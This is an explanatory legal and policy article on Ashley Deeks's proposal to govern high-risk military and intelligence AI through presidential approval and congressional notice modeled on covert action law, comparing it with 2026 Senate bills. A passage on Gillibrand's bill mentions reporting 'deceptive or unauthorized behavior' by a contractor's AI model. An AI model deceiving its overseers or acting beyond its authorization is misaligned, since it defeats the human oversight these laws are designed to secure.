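# Ashley Deeks's proposal to regulate national-security AI like covert action

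## What is covert action, and how does American law control it?

In *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action* (2023), Ashley Deeks proposed that the president personally approve the riskiest military and intelligence uses of artificial intelligence and report them to Congress, as federal law already requires for covert action. Deeks is a law professor at the University of Virginia. In 2021–22 she was deputy legal adviser at the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy. She modeled the proposal on the covert action statute, section 3093 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

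### What counts as covert action

The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* defines covert action as any US government activity meant "to influence political, economic, or military conditions abroad" where the government intends to keep its own role hidden from the public. The effects may be visible, such as the fall of a regime or the arrival of new weapons for rebels, even though the government's part in them is secret. *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (DeVine 2022), a guide from the Congressional Research Service, contrasts this with a clandestine operation, which hides the activity itself. Its examples of covert action include the coup that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) organized in Iran in 1953, the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, aid to the Afghan mujahidin in the 1980s and the 2011 raid on Osama bin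 Laden's compound.

The statute's definition excludes several kinds of activity, even when they are secret. It excludes activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, such as recruiting a foreign informant. It also excludes traditional counterintelligence, diplomacy and law enforcement, as well as routine support for other agencies' overt work abroad.

For military technology, the most important exclusion is the one for "traditional military activities". The statute does not define the phrase, but the members of Congress who settled the final text in 1991 explained it in their report, which DeVine quotes. They described operations by military personnel under a US military commander, connected with hostilities that are under way or for which planning has been approved, where the US role in the overall operation is public or will become so. A single raid within such a campaign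 can qualify even if the US never acknowledges it.

Routine support for these operations is exempt too. The Senate intelligence committee counted false documents and hidden stores of equipment as routine. It considered secretly recruiting or training foreigners to help a US operation to be more than routine, and so to need the president's approval. The Defense Department calls such work "operational preparation of the environment", which it treats as a traditional military activity. In 2009 the House intelligence committee complained that the department applied this label wherever "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation might one day exist".

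A president may assign a covert action to any agency, including the military. DeVine cites a former deputy director of the CIA who described the bin Laden raid as a covert action under a military chain of command. Two similar raids can therefore fall under different laws, even if the military carries out both. If a raid is a covert action, the president signs a document and Congress's intelligence committees normally hear about it beforehand. Otherwise, the armed services committees usually hear about it afterwards.

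### From the finding to Congress

In the signed document, called a finding, the president must determine that the action is "necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives" and important to national security. Both are matters of judgment, and the statute does not prescribe any evidence for them. Deeks still sees value in the first test, because to attest that a covert action is necessary, the executive must have considered the alternatives and found them worse.

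A finding must be in writing. If the United States must act immediately, before one can be prepared, the president may decide first, but someone must record the decision as the president makes it, and a written finding must follow within 48 hours. Otherwise, a finding cannot approve anything that has already happened. It must name every agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and disclose any plan for outsiders, such as a foreign government, to do either. It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or any federal statute, though the clause does not mention international law. A companion section, 3094, bars agencies from spending money on a covert action until the finding exists.

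The president must then report the finding in writing to the House and Senate intelligence committees, as soon as possible after approving it and before the action starts. From then on, the agencies involved must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures, and must give them material they request, such as the legal basis for the action. These continuing duties are limited to some extent by the need to keep sources and methods secret.

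In "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", the president may limit the initial report to eight congressional leaders, known as the Gang of Eight: the Speaker and minority leader of the House, the majority and minority leaders of the Senate, and the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee. The president must give written reasons for the restriction. The other committee members learn that a restricted finding exists and receive a general description of it. Within 180 days, the president must either open the finding to all members of both committees or send the eight leaders a new statement of why access must stay limited. Each new statement starts another 180 days, so a restriction can in principle last indefinitely.

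Under the statute, a president who gives Congress no advance notice of a covert action must "fully inform" the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion" and explain why there was no prior notice. The statute does not specify a number of days. The late notice goes to the full committees, and the Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) points out that the president apparently cannot notify only the Gang of Eight afterwards.

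The president must report any significant change to an approved action, or any significant new undertaking under it, in the same way as the original finding. To judge whether an undertaking is significant, the president must consider six factors, including a significant risk of loss of life, the money involved, and a foreseeable risk of serious damage to diplomatic relations if the activity leaked. (Deeks built her threshold for AI largely from the risks to life and diplomatic relations.) Whatever the finding contains, the government may not conduct a covert action intended to influence "United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".

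Congress cannot veto a covert action at any point. A neighboring section of the U.S. Code provides that an intelligence activity can begin without the committees' approval. Members can object in private, and they have some power over money. According to the Congressional Research Service, initial funding for a covert action generally comes from a CIA contingency reserve, which the executive usually has to ask Congress to refill each year. This gives Congress more influence over a long program than over a quick one, which may be finished before the next budget.

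### How the law took this shape

When President Eisenhower approved the 1953 coup in Iran, no statute required him to tell Congress, and no committee specialized in overseeing intelligence. The Hughes-Ryan Amendment became law in December 1974, after disclosures about secret operations in Southeast Asia. It barred spending on CIA operations abroad, other than intelligence gathering, "unless and until the President finds" each one important to national security and reports it to Congress "in a timely fashion". The term "finding" comes from that verb. Requiring a finding for each operation made it harder for presidents to claim ignorance of what the CIA had done. But the amendment covered only the CIA, and it did not require findings to be in writing or Congress to be notified in advance.

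Another flaw was that the reports went to six committees, none of them devoted to intelligence, according to Erwin (2013) in *Covert Action*, a legislative history for Congress. The remedy, permanent intelligence committees, came out of a Senate inquiry led by Frank Church of Idaho. It began in January 1975, weeks after the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had spied on antiwar activists. The Church Committee interviewed some 800 witnesses and concluded that the agencies had undermined citizens' rights mainly because nobody had applied the Constitution's checks and balances to them, according to the U.S. Senate Historical Office's *Senate Select Committee to Study Governmental Operations with Respect to Intelligence Activities*. The Senate set up its permanent committee in 1976, and the House followed in 1977.

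In April 1980 President Carter sent a military mission to rescue American hostages in Iran without telling the new committees, which learned of it only after it had failed. Most members reportedly accepted the need for secrecy, but Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, took the silence as a sign of distrust. He suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group, "so that at least somebody in the oversight mechanism would know". That year Congress wrote such a group, the Gang of Eight, into law. It also generally required notice before an operation begins, provided for late notice, and reduced the committees that receive notice to the two intelligence committees.

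The Iran-Contra affair exposed the weakness of the late-notice route. Officials in the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to fund the Contras, rebels fighting the government of Nicaragua. Israel had already transferred arms to Iran before Reagan signed a finding for the Iranian side, dated January 17, 1986. In the finding, which the Los Angeles Times (1987) printed, Reagan directed William Casey, the director of central intelligence, "to refrain from reporting this Finding to the Congress" until the president decided otherwise. Months later, Casey reached an agreement with the leaders of the Senate committee that they would get advance notice whenever an ongoing operation was going to supply significant military equipment for the first time. The majority report of the congressional investigation, as excerpted in the Los Angeles Times' *IRAN-CONTRA AFFAIR*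 (1987), blamed "secrecy, deception and disdain for the law".

Reagan responded in 1987 with a directive that required written findings and forbade retroactive ones. Any later president could have revoked it without Congress, so legislators wanted to put the same rules in a statute and add a deadline for late notice. According to Erwin, the Senate passed a bill in 1988 that set the deadline at 48 hours, but the House never voted on it. In 1990 both chambers passed a broader bill whose accompanying report called for notice "within a few days", and President George H. W. Bush refused to sign it, citing that language among his reasons. He accepted a revised version in August 1991 and said he was pleased that its provision on timely notice did not substantively change the existing requirement.

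The 1991 law is essentially today's covert action statute. It defined covert action in statute for the first time and extended the requirement of a finding to every agency. A president can no longer approve an operation orally without leaving a record, or approve it long after the fact. But Congress did not get a fixed deadline for notice, so a president can still withhold it for an unspecified period.

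The last large revision, in 2010, dealt with briefings restricted to the Gang of Eight. Critics objected that its members could not take notes, consult their lawyers or talk to committee colleagues about what they heard. The House intelligence committee tried to move the power to restrict briefings from the president to the committees, and the White House threatened a veto. Congress settled for requiring written reasons for a restriction, a 180-day review of it, and a general description for excluded members.

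### War powers and cyber operations

Two other laws require notice of dangerous operations within 48 hours. Deeks cites the older one, the War Powers Resolution of 1973, as a second precedent for her proposal. The resolution requires the president to consult Congress "in every possible instance" before sending forces into hostilities. If there is no declaration of war, the president must also send a written report to the leaders of both chambers within 48 hours of sending forces into actual or imminent hostilities, or of certain other deployments of combat-equipped forces. The report must give the circumstances, the legal authority and the expected scope and duration.

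If the report concerns actual or imminent hostilities, it also starts a time limit, which covert action law lacks. The president must end the use of force within 60 days unless Congress declares war, authorizes the operation, extends the period or cannot meet because of an attack on the country. The president can add up to 30 days by certifying that the troops need the time to withdraw safely. Since 2023, a separate provision, the U.S. Code's *Report on hostilities involving United States Armed Forces*, has required a report within 48 hours of any incident in which US forces are involved in an attack or hostilities, unless the War Powers process already covers it.

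The newer law, Section 395 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, covers military hacking. Enacted in 2017, it requires the secretary of defense to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours after a "sensitive military cyber operation". The term covers offensive and defensive operations intended to cause a cyber effect on a foreign country or terrorist group with which US forces are not in open, acknowledged hostilities. The operation must normally also be rated medium or high for at least one listed risk, such as collateral effects, political retaliation or unwanted detection. The next section of the code sets the same deadline for reporting any use of a cyber capability as a weapon, and requires quarterly reports on the military's own reviews of whether such capabilities are lawful. Neither section requires the president's signature, and both exempt covert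 actions, which have their own procedure.

For years, Pentagon officials were unsure whether a secret cyber operation outside a war zone was a traditional military activity or a covert action that required a finding, and this uncertainty hindered operations. In 2018 Congress resolved the question by declaring clandestine military cyber operations to be traditional military activities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), Congress did this partly to give the Defense Department more freedom to act without the heavier oversight that comes with covert action.

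## What would Deeks's statute require?

Deeks published her essay on July 25, 2023, when members of Congress were proposing many plans to regulate AI. In June, Senator Chuck Schumer had announced a framework with broad objectives and nine panels to discuss hard questions, but no legislative language. Senator Michael Bennet wanted a new federal agency for AI, and Representative Ted Lieu and others wanted a national commission. Most of the proposals focused on consumers, and Deeks found only a few provisions that concerned national security. No bill would have created a framework statute for national-security AI, which is a law that specifies who must make decisions, what standard they must apply and what reports are required, but leaves the individual decisions to the executive.

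Senator Gary Peters's bills came closest, because they dealt with the government's own use of AI. The U.S. Senate's *Transparent Automated Governance Act* (2023) would have required agencies to tell people when an automated system had influenced an important decision about them, and to give them a way to appeal. It covered decisions about such things as jobs, public benefits, credit, housing and asylum. A right of appeal does little for a person targeted by a secret military system. Another Peters bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Leadership To Enable Accountable Deployment Act* (2023), would have given agencies chief AI officers and governance boards. Agencies would have reported the officers' appointments to the Senate homeland security committee and the House oversight committee, rather than to the armed services or intelligence committees.

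At least one bill that year directly concerned military AI. In May, Senator Edward Markey and three colleagues introduced the *Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act of 2023*, which would have barred federal money for launching a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked "meaningful human control". The bill would have blocked one use of AI without creating a procedure for approving others.

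Deeks thought military and intelligence AI was just as likely to create significant risks as the AI the public uses. An unsafe system could derail American military and foreign policy, destabilize relations between states and lead other countries to retaliate in kind. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies had already published policies on reliable AI, but they could rewrite those policies without Congress. Deeks thought history showed that they needed a basic statute to work within.

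Deeks's statute aims to ensure that the president personally approves high-risk uses of AI, that senior policymakers and lawyers in the executive branch have the chance to debate them, and that Congress knows the United States is using such tools.

### Which tools would need approval

Deeks names four kinds of tool that carry the highest risk:

- tools that could autonomously start an armed conflict or use nuclear weapons
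- tools that autonomously start using kinetic force, meaning physical force such as gunfire or missiles
- tools that lead directly to decisions to detain or prosecute people
- tools that might cause dangerous geopolitical tensions if adversaries discovered them

She then condenses the list into a single test. The statute would cover a tool that poses "a significant risk of loss of life" or whose existence or use, if leaked, would pose a reasonably foreseeable risk of serious damage to US diplomatic or military relations.

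Deeks borrows wording from the covert action statute, adds military relations to it, and uses it for a different purpose. Under the existing statute, every covert action needs a finding, however small or safe, and the two risks affect only whether the president must report a new step under that finding. In Deeks's version, those risks determine whether the president has to sign anything at all. Someone must therefore estimate how dangerous a tool is before anyone knows which procedure applies, and she does not say who would make or check that estimate.

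The test leaves out some tools on her list. Software that helps decide whom to detain, for example, may not threaten lives or foreign relations, so Congress would have to name detention and prosecution to be sure the statute covers them.

In another respect the test is wider than the list, because it does not mention autonomy. Deeks's 2024 Just Security article *The Double Black Box*, which preceded her book of the same name, describes Defense Department software that searches thousands of hours of drone footage for threats and potential targets. If a person still decides whether to strike, the software does not start the use of force by itself. But it could get someone killed by marking the wrong person, and the president might well have to approve it under the test's wording.

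### The AI Determination and the reports to Congress

Before authorizing a high-risk tool, the president would have to sign a document that Deeks calls an AI Determination. It would have to:

- briefly describe the tool
- determine that using it is necessary to promote US national security
- name the agency or agencies that may use it
- assess that its use would not violate the Constitution or US law
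- conclude that the benefits of using it outweigh the risks

The president would then have to notify "certain congressional committees" shortly after signing. Deeks suggests that Congress could also require the president to keep those committees "fully and currently informed" about the tool's use, as covert action law does. These updates would include significant failures and significant changes in how an agency uses the tool.

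More tentatively, she suggests a possible ban on any use of high-risk AI that is intended to influence American political processes, public opinion, policies or media, or is highly likely to do so. Her example is deepfakes, fabricated video or audio that seems real. Suppose an agency makes a fake video of a foreign general and aims it at his own troops. Americans may see it online and believe it. The ban in the covert action statute would not cover this case, because the agency did not intend to influence Americans. Deeks's ban would cover it if the video was highly likely to affect American opinion and also met the test for high-risk AI, for instance because exposure of the American role would seriously damage relations with the general's government.

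### What she changed

| | Covert action statute | Deeks's AI statute |
|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Every covert action | AI tools that meet the risk test |
| Standard | Necessary to support identifiable foreign policy objectives, and important to national security | Necessary to promote national security |
| Benefits and risks | No express weighing | Benefits must outweigh risks |
| Legality | A finding cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or a statute | The president assesses that use would not violate the Constitution or US law |
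| First notice to Congress | Generally before the action starts | Within a short period after signature |
| Who receives it | Intelligence committees or, in extraordinary circumstances, the Gang of Eight | Committees that Congress would choose |
| Later reports | Significant failures and changes | Significant failures and changes |
| US politics | No action intended to influence it | No use intended or highly likely to influence it |
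| Emergency approval | Written finding within 48 hours | Not addressed |

The most important change is in the timing of notice. Deeks praises the covert action statute because advance notice lets a few people outside the executive offer a "reality check" on the need for an operation and its risks. Under her proposal, however, an agency could already be using a tool when the committees first hear of it. The phrase "a short period of time" is also as vague as "in a timely fashion", the wording at issue in the Iran-Contra affair. Congress could fix the vagueness by setting a deadline in days or hours.

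Her standard is also broader. A covert action must support identifiable foreign policy objectives, which gives the committees something to measure the results against. Deeks would instead require that an AI tool promote national security, which almost any military tool does in some sense. She does not explain the change, but the older wording would suit many AI tools badly. Software that guards a military network, for example, protects the country without advancing any particular foreign policy. Her wording is stricter in one way, since an AI tool would have to be "necessary" to promote national security, while a covert action need only be "important" to it.

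Deeks's statute would require the president to state, over a signature, that the benefits outweigh the risks. Under current law, a president can meet the legal standard for a covert-action finding without stating that the operation is worth its dangers. Deeks does not say what evidence, such as test results or error rates, should support the president's judgment.

Her essay does not mention several other parts of covert action law, including the rule against approving an operation after the fact, the bar on spending money before a finding exists, and a 2014 requirement that the president have a written plan for responding if a type of covert activity becomes public without authorization. The essay is a short proposal rather than a draft bill, and Congress could copy any of these provisions. The spending bar would be especially useful because it gives the agencies' own budget officials and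 lawyers a reason to insist on a signed document.

### Variants, and the lawyers she expects to follow

Deeks offers Congress several ways to adjust the plan. If presidential approval seemed too burdensome or slow, Cabinet-level officials could approve the tools their own agencies deploy and send the determinations to the committees that oversee those agencies. That would be easier to run, but the president could more easily claim ignorance, as presidents could before the Hughes-Ryan Amendment. Congress could also lengthen or shorten the list of tools the statute covers.

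Congress could instead write separate statutes for the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which have different missions, legal authorities and oversight committees. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is part of both, so Congress would have to decide which statute governed it.

Whichever version Congress chose, Deeks expects the executive would set up a process for drafting the determinations and checking that they are lawful. She points to covert action, for which various administrations have used a group of lawyers from several agencies to review draft findings.

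Interagency review would be a real change for the military. As Deeks explained in *Will Cyber Autonomy Undercut Democratic Accountability?* (2020), military lawyers normally review new weapons without involving civilian agencies, and they advise commanders in wartime without consulting even the Defense Department's general counsel. She acknowledged that interagency review can be slow. Under President Obama, officials argued for weeks over whether to warn countries that the United States planned to sabotage computer services located there and used by the Islamic State.

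In her Just Security article, Deeks urged the executive to create a review process for high-risk AI whether or not Congress passes a statute. She suggested copying the processes that Presidents Obama and Biden set up for targeted killings and, reportedly, for offensive cyber operations. Senior officials would then debate the AI tools, but the process would not by itself ensure that Congress learned of them.

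### A hypothetical example: a cyber defense that strikes back

Suppose that US Cyber Command, which runs the military's operations in computer networks, wants to deploy an AI system that detects an intrusion, traces it to a foreign network and disables that network, all without a person's approval. The NSA reportedly planned something similar. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *NSA planned automated cyberwarfare program*, former NSA contractor Edward Snowden described a program called MonsterMind that could automatically retaliate against foreign cyberattacks. Deeks used clashing cyber tools as an example in a March 2026 lecture, according to the summary in *Accountability Within the Double Black Box* (Handrinos, 2026).

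Such a system is attractive because it can respond to an attack that may move faster than a person can react. In her 2020 article, Deeks cited a Defense Department tool that was already inspecting three million packets of data per second on one unclassified system.

The tool very probably meets the risk test. Attackers often route their operations through other people's computers, so it might strike a country that had nothing to do with the intrusion, and that country might strike back. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, warned that an automated counterattack might accidentally crash an airplane.

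Some scholars consider fears of cyber escalation overblown, partly because states have so far seldom escalated and may lack the right tool when they want to retaliate. Deeks answers that autonomy could weaken these restraints. An autonomous system may need less manual preparation to break into a network, and two such systems may interact in ways that neither side planned, as trading algorithms have in stock market "flash crashes". Another state could deliberately provoke such a clash between two of its adversaries. The case for presidential approval would be much weaker for a system that only blocked intruders inside the military's own networks.

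Other laws already cover the tool in part. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that covert action rules extend to cyber capabilities used in a covert action, so the president would have to sign a finding if the CIA used the tool that way. Cyber Command's secret operations generally need no finding, but the U.S. Code requires notice to the defense committees within 48 hours of sensitive operations, as well as quarterly briefings. Both come after the fact, and Deeks pointed out that a confrontation could escalate significantly within 48 hours.

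Deeks's essay limits the new statute to uses "not otherwise covered by existing reporting statutes". The Pentagon could argue that the 48-hour rule already covers this tool, so her statute would not apply. But that rule applies to individual operations, while an AI Determination would approve the tool itself, and Congress would need to spell out the difference.

If the executive followed the covert action model, lawyers and policy officials from several agencies would draft the document. They would have an unusual opportunity to shape the tool's limits, because programmers must build in many of them before the tool is used. In 2020, Deeks proposed limits that included hard stops on escalation and a requirement that operators be able to reverse the tool's effects. She also quoted Tim McFarland's suggestion that a cyber weapon might find targets by itself but need a person's approval before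 attacking. Cyber Command would probably object that waiting for approval defeats the purpose of automation.

The president would sign an AI Determination that describes the tool and names Cyber Command as its user. To call the tool necessary, the president would have to reject weaker options, such as blocking the intruder without counterattacking.

The legal assessment would be harder. Congress has authorized the military to respond in foreign cyberspace to systematic attack campaigns by Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Deeks thought the executive would struggle to rely on that authority unless the tool responded only to attacks with those countries' signatures. The president might instead invoke the commander in chief's constitutional powers. The president would also have to conclude that a faster defense was worth the risk of hitting the wrong country. The ban on influencing American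 politics would rarely matter, though it might if the tool could shut down a foreign website that many Americans use for news.

The congressional committees would hear about the tool soon after the signature, possibly when it was already running. That would still be earlier than under the 48-hour rule, unless the tool was used to strike almost immediately. This earlier notice is a large part of the case for approving the tool itself rather than each strike because, as Deeks argued in 2020, nobody will have time to consult Congress about particular strikes once such a system is in use.

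Suppose that three months later the tool traces an intrusion to a friendly country and disables a hospital network that the attackers had been using as cover. The president would have to report this as a significant failure, and the secretary of defense would probably have to send the defense committees a separate notice within 48 hours. If Cyber Command later let the tool strike a wider range of networks, the president would have to report that as a significant change. Deeks does not say whether the change would also require a new AI Determination.

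## What did the idea become in "The Double Black Box", and how close has Congress come?

After 2023, Deeks kept the core of her proposal and built a larger program around it. She outlined the program in her August 2024 Just Security article and developed it in a 2025 book, *The Double Black Box*, which is about how to hold the executive branch accountable when it uses AI in secret.

### The double black box

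The outer box is government secrecy. Military and intelligence agencies hide much of their work from adversaries, and therefore from the public. Even government officials see only part of it. In a July 2025 Lawfare interview, Deeks gave the example of a Justice Department lawyer who has clearance for a case about nuclear secrets but will not learn about a counterterrorism operation elsewhere in the world.

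The inner box is the AI itself. Deeks is mainly concerned with neural networks, which turn data into predictions or recommendations using a very large number of values that training adjusts. No single value stands for "terrorist", so even a system's designers generally cannot tell why it flagged one person in drone footage and ignored another. Researchers are looking for ways to explain such systems, but Deeks doubts they will succeed soon. As she understands it, making a system easier to explain tends to make it less effective. A system can also produce a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its answer.

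Her interviewer, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, objected that people are opaque too and often give false reasons for what they did, sometimes without knowing it. Deeks agreed, but said Congress can call in a Treasury secretary and keep asking questions until the answers make sense, which would be harder to do with a machine.

Deeks is concerned about four "public law values": legality, competence, accountability and the duty to give reasons. Secrecy already makes it hard to tell whether the government is respecting them, and AI makes it harder for each one. Faiza Patel's review of the book, *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI* (2025), recounts several of Deeks's examples. Government lawyers may be unable to trace the data a contractor used to train a system, which makes it hard to judge whether using the system is legal. Legislators may not know that an autonomous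 weapon contributed to civilian deaths, or that analysts used AI to produce an important intelligence report, so they may not know which incidents to investigate. If a strike goes wrong, it may be unclear whether the operator, the commander or the software's supplier is at fault. Officials who do not want to defend a decision can already cite classification, and with AI they may also be unable to explain the decision.

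Deeks chose these values partly because they don't determine whether the United States should build a particular weapon. She told Rozenshtein that in a polarized country, people who disagree about what the government should do may still agree on how it should decide. They may never agree on whether to use facial recognition against a foreign group that some consider terrorists and others freedom fighters, or whether to use AI to interfere in foreign elections. But she expects people on the left and the right to want the government to act lawfully and officials to answer for their choices.

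### How the proposal grew

The plan still centers on presidential approval and notice to Congress. In the interview, Deeks described high-risk AI as mainly tools that can kill people or lead to their detention, along with cyber tools that might accidentally start a conflict.

In the 2024 article, Deeks added a fallback. If Congress cannot agree on a framework statute, she wrote, it should at least require the executive to report on its use of national-security AI. Congress could, for example, model the requirement on the rules for reporting offensive cyber operations or on the War Powers Resolution's reporting rules for presidents. A reporting requirement would be easier to pass but much weaker. Congress would learn which tools the agencies were using, but the president would not have to approve any of them or weigh their benefits against their risks.

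Deeks also proposed a Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with members from both chambers, a permanent staff and possibly a subcommittee for national security. She reasoned that Congress has few staff who understand the technology, and that members can make little use of a notice if they don't know what to ask about it.

By 2025 Deeks was citing a second model, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which generally requires the government to get an order from a special court before it wiretaps suspected foreign agents in the United States. She cited it again alongside covert action law in a March 2026 lecture at Carnegie Mellon University, which Handrinos summarized. For her, the surveillance law is another case in which Congress set a procedure for important decisions that the executive makes in secret. That law requires a judge's approval, whereas the president alone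 approves a covert action. Deeks did not propose that judges approve AI tools, and she told Rozenshtein that she did not expect much from the courts.

Her position on nuclear weapons changed more. Under the 2023 plan, a president could have authorized a tool able to use nuclear weapons by signing an AI Determination. According to Patel, the book instead proposes a ban on AI in nuclear command and control, so a president could not authorize such a tool. Unlike most of her program, which sets procedures, the ban limits what the government may do with AI. It could cover more than the launch itself, since nuclear command and control includes the networks that warn of an attack and carry orders.

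Other parts of the program do not require a new statute. Besides the executive review process she urged in 2024, Deeks wants the military to explain publicly why it uses AI in its decisions and how it will comply with international law. She also hopes foreign allies will act as a check, because they sometimes learn about secret American tools when their forces work alongside American ones, and they can refuse to cooperate if they think a tool is unlawful.

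Rozenshtein pointed out that most of this opens only the outer box. A president can sign a document and a committee can hold a hearing without anyone learning why a system chose a target. Deeks conceded that oversight would probably not reach the inner box directly, but she thought it could pressure the people best able to look inside. If members of Congress regularly ask why a system picked one target over another, officials have a reason to buy systems that offer some explanation. If a tool keeps making mistakes, Congress can cut off its funding until it becomes more accurate. Cutting funding seems the stronger method, because Congress can measure a tool's errors without understanding what caused them.

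Deeks was less sure that Congress would want to do any of this. Competition with China is one of the few things both parties agree on, and she acknowledged that Congress might choose not to act if China were pulling ahead in AI. At Carnegie Mellon, she predicted that Congress would keep taking small steps unless a major crisis led to something larger.

### The bills of 2026

According to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026), the Defense Department in February 2026 rejected safeguards that Anthropic, the maker of the chatbot Claude, wanted in its contract. The department then labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk and signed a contract with its competitor OpenAI. Senator Elissa Slotkin, who introduced a bill on military AI in March, argued that the dispute might not have happened if such limits had already been law, according to BGR's *This New AI Bill Would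 Do More Than Just Ban Surveilling Americans*.

Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* would ban three uses of AI by the Defense Department: launching or detonating a nuclear weapon, monitoring people in the United States without an individualized legal basis, and using lethal force through autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision". The secretary of defense could waive only the third ban. In June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which has a longer list of prohibitions and an approval process for "high-consequence" uses. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would set up a system of technical and legal reviews. It includes an exemption for some weapons that no human operator continuously monitors.

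The table compares Deeks's statute with Slotkin's waiver, the Coons–Reed exemption and Gillibrand's approval process.

| | Deeks | Slotkin | Coons and Reed | Gillibrand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | The president | The secretary of defense, who cannot delegate the decision | The secretary of defense | An under secretary of defense, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, or someone more senior |
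| Who hears about it | Committees that Congress would choose | The defense committees and Congress as a whole | The defense committees | The armed services committees |
| When | Shortly after signature | Within 5 days after a waiver | At least 30 days before the exemption takes effect | 15 days before first deployment, or up to 48 hours after it in extraordinary circumstances |
| Can Congress object? | No formal power | No formal power | Yes, any one defense committee can block the exemption | No formal power |

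None of these bills gives the president a role, a large departure from Deeks's plan. Slotkin's waiver comes closest, and it resembles Deeks's variant in which Cabinet officials could approve their own agencies' tools. The bills also cover only the Defense Department, not the CIA, and none of their notices would go to the intelligence committees.

Slotkin's bill sets a stricter standard of evidence than Deeks's essay. The secretary would have to certify that the weapon is no more likely to act against its commander's intent than trained human operators doing the same job under equivalent conditions. The notice to Congress would include the test results. Some systems would fail such a comparison. According to Just Security, Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting software, correctly identified tanks 60 percent of the time in early tests, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. In snow,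 its accuracy fell to 30 percent. But the standard works only if someone has measured how often people make mistakes at the same task, and there may be no such record for a new kind of weapon.

A waiver would last up to a year, and the secretary could renew it. If the department substantially changed the weapon's algorithms, missions or targets, the secretary would have to tell Congress within five days. The notice would normally be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, so the public might learn that a waiver existed, whereas findings under covert action law are secret.

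The Coons–Reed bill would give Congress the most power, though only over one kind of weapon. Normally, an under secretary would review an autonomous weapon before development and again before the military fielded it, and Congress would receive an annual report. The exemption is for a weapon that the secretary considers safer and more reliable without continuous human supervision than the supervised alternatives. The secretary would have to notify the congressional defense committees, which are the armed services and appropriations committees of both chambers, and wait 30 days. If any committee objected, the weapon would remain subject to the normal rules, including the requirement that personnel consistently monitor it. (Just Security describes the exemption as covering weapons under continuous human supervision, but the bill's text applies it to weapons without such supervision.)

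This goes further than Deeks's proposal or the covert action statute, neither of which gives a committee a veto. It may also be unconstitutional. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let one chamber of Congress overturn an executive decision without passing a new statute. The same reasoning would probably apply to a veto by a single committee.

Gillibrand's bill covers the widest range of tools. Its high-consequence uses include software that recommends targets for lethal strikes, even when a person makes the final decision, and much military AI is of this kind. In a sworn court declaration in June 2026, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that a version of Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had contributed to work in Maven during the war with Iran. The military had used Maven to help strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours. A tool like this would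 probably need the president's signature under Deeks's test. Gillibrand's bill would instead require written approval from a senior Pentagon official, after testing, legal review and documentation of the ways the tool can fail.

Her bill is also the only one of the three that would generally require notice before a tool goes into use. But the secretary would have to notify the committees only before the first deployment of a "category" of high-consequence application, so the Pentagon could argue that one notice about targeting software also covers a different targeting system it deploys later. A separate rule would require the secretary to report certain incidents within seven days, including stolen models, tampered training data and deceptive or unauthorized behavior by a contractor's AI model. That comes close to the continuing reports on failures that Deeks wants, although it mainly covers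 security and model behavior rather than mistaken strikes.

The bills differ most over the cyber defense tool in the earlier example, which disables foreign networks without a person's approval. Slotkin's ban on autonomous weapons would not normally affect it, because the tool is not meant to kill. Coons and Reed exempt autonomous cyber capabilities that are "reasonably judged to be non-lethal". Gillibrand would require approval and notice, because her list includes AI that supports cyber operations likely to have effects outside the department's own systems. Two of the three bills would therefore do little about autonomous cyber operations, which Deeks chose as a case study for her book partly because they show how quickly Congress can lose its say over the use of force.

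### The defense authorization act

Bills like these rarely pass on their own, so senators usually try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defense policy and authorizes military spending. The Senate Armed Services Committee voted 18 to 9 on June 10 to approve its version for fiscal 2027, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* found that the provisions on autonomous weapons and AI largely follow the Coons–Reed bill.

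Just Security describes two main sections. Section 1647 would require reviews of autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting, both during design and before fielding. It would sort these systems into two levels of risk and create a repository of their failures. Commanders and operators would have to keep "ultimate human responsibility", including the ability to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force. Section 1653 would direct the secretary of defense to write regulations that keep every use of force under an accountable human chain of command. Just Security does not mention a role for the president in either section, or say whether the committee kept the Coons–Reed bill's power to object.

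The committee's bill also contains Slotkin's three bans, but without the waiver. Omitting the waiver makes the ban on autonomous weapons stricter on paper, but it also removes the part of Slotkin's bill most like a covert action finding, in which a senior official signs a justification and sends it to Congress. The ban applies only when human judgment falls below an "appropriate" level, and the Pentagon would have a large say in what counts as appropriate. Slotkin's bill would have required a secretary who wanted to go below that level to explain why to Congress. Without a waiver, the secretary has more reason to conclude that the level of judgment is appropriate.

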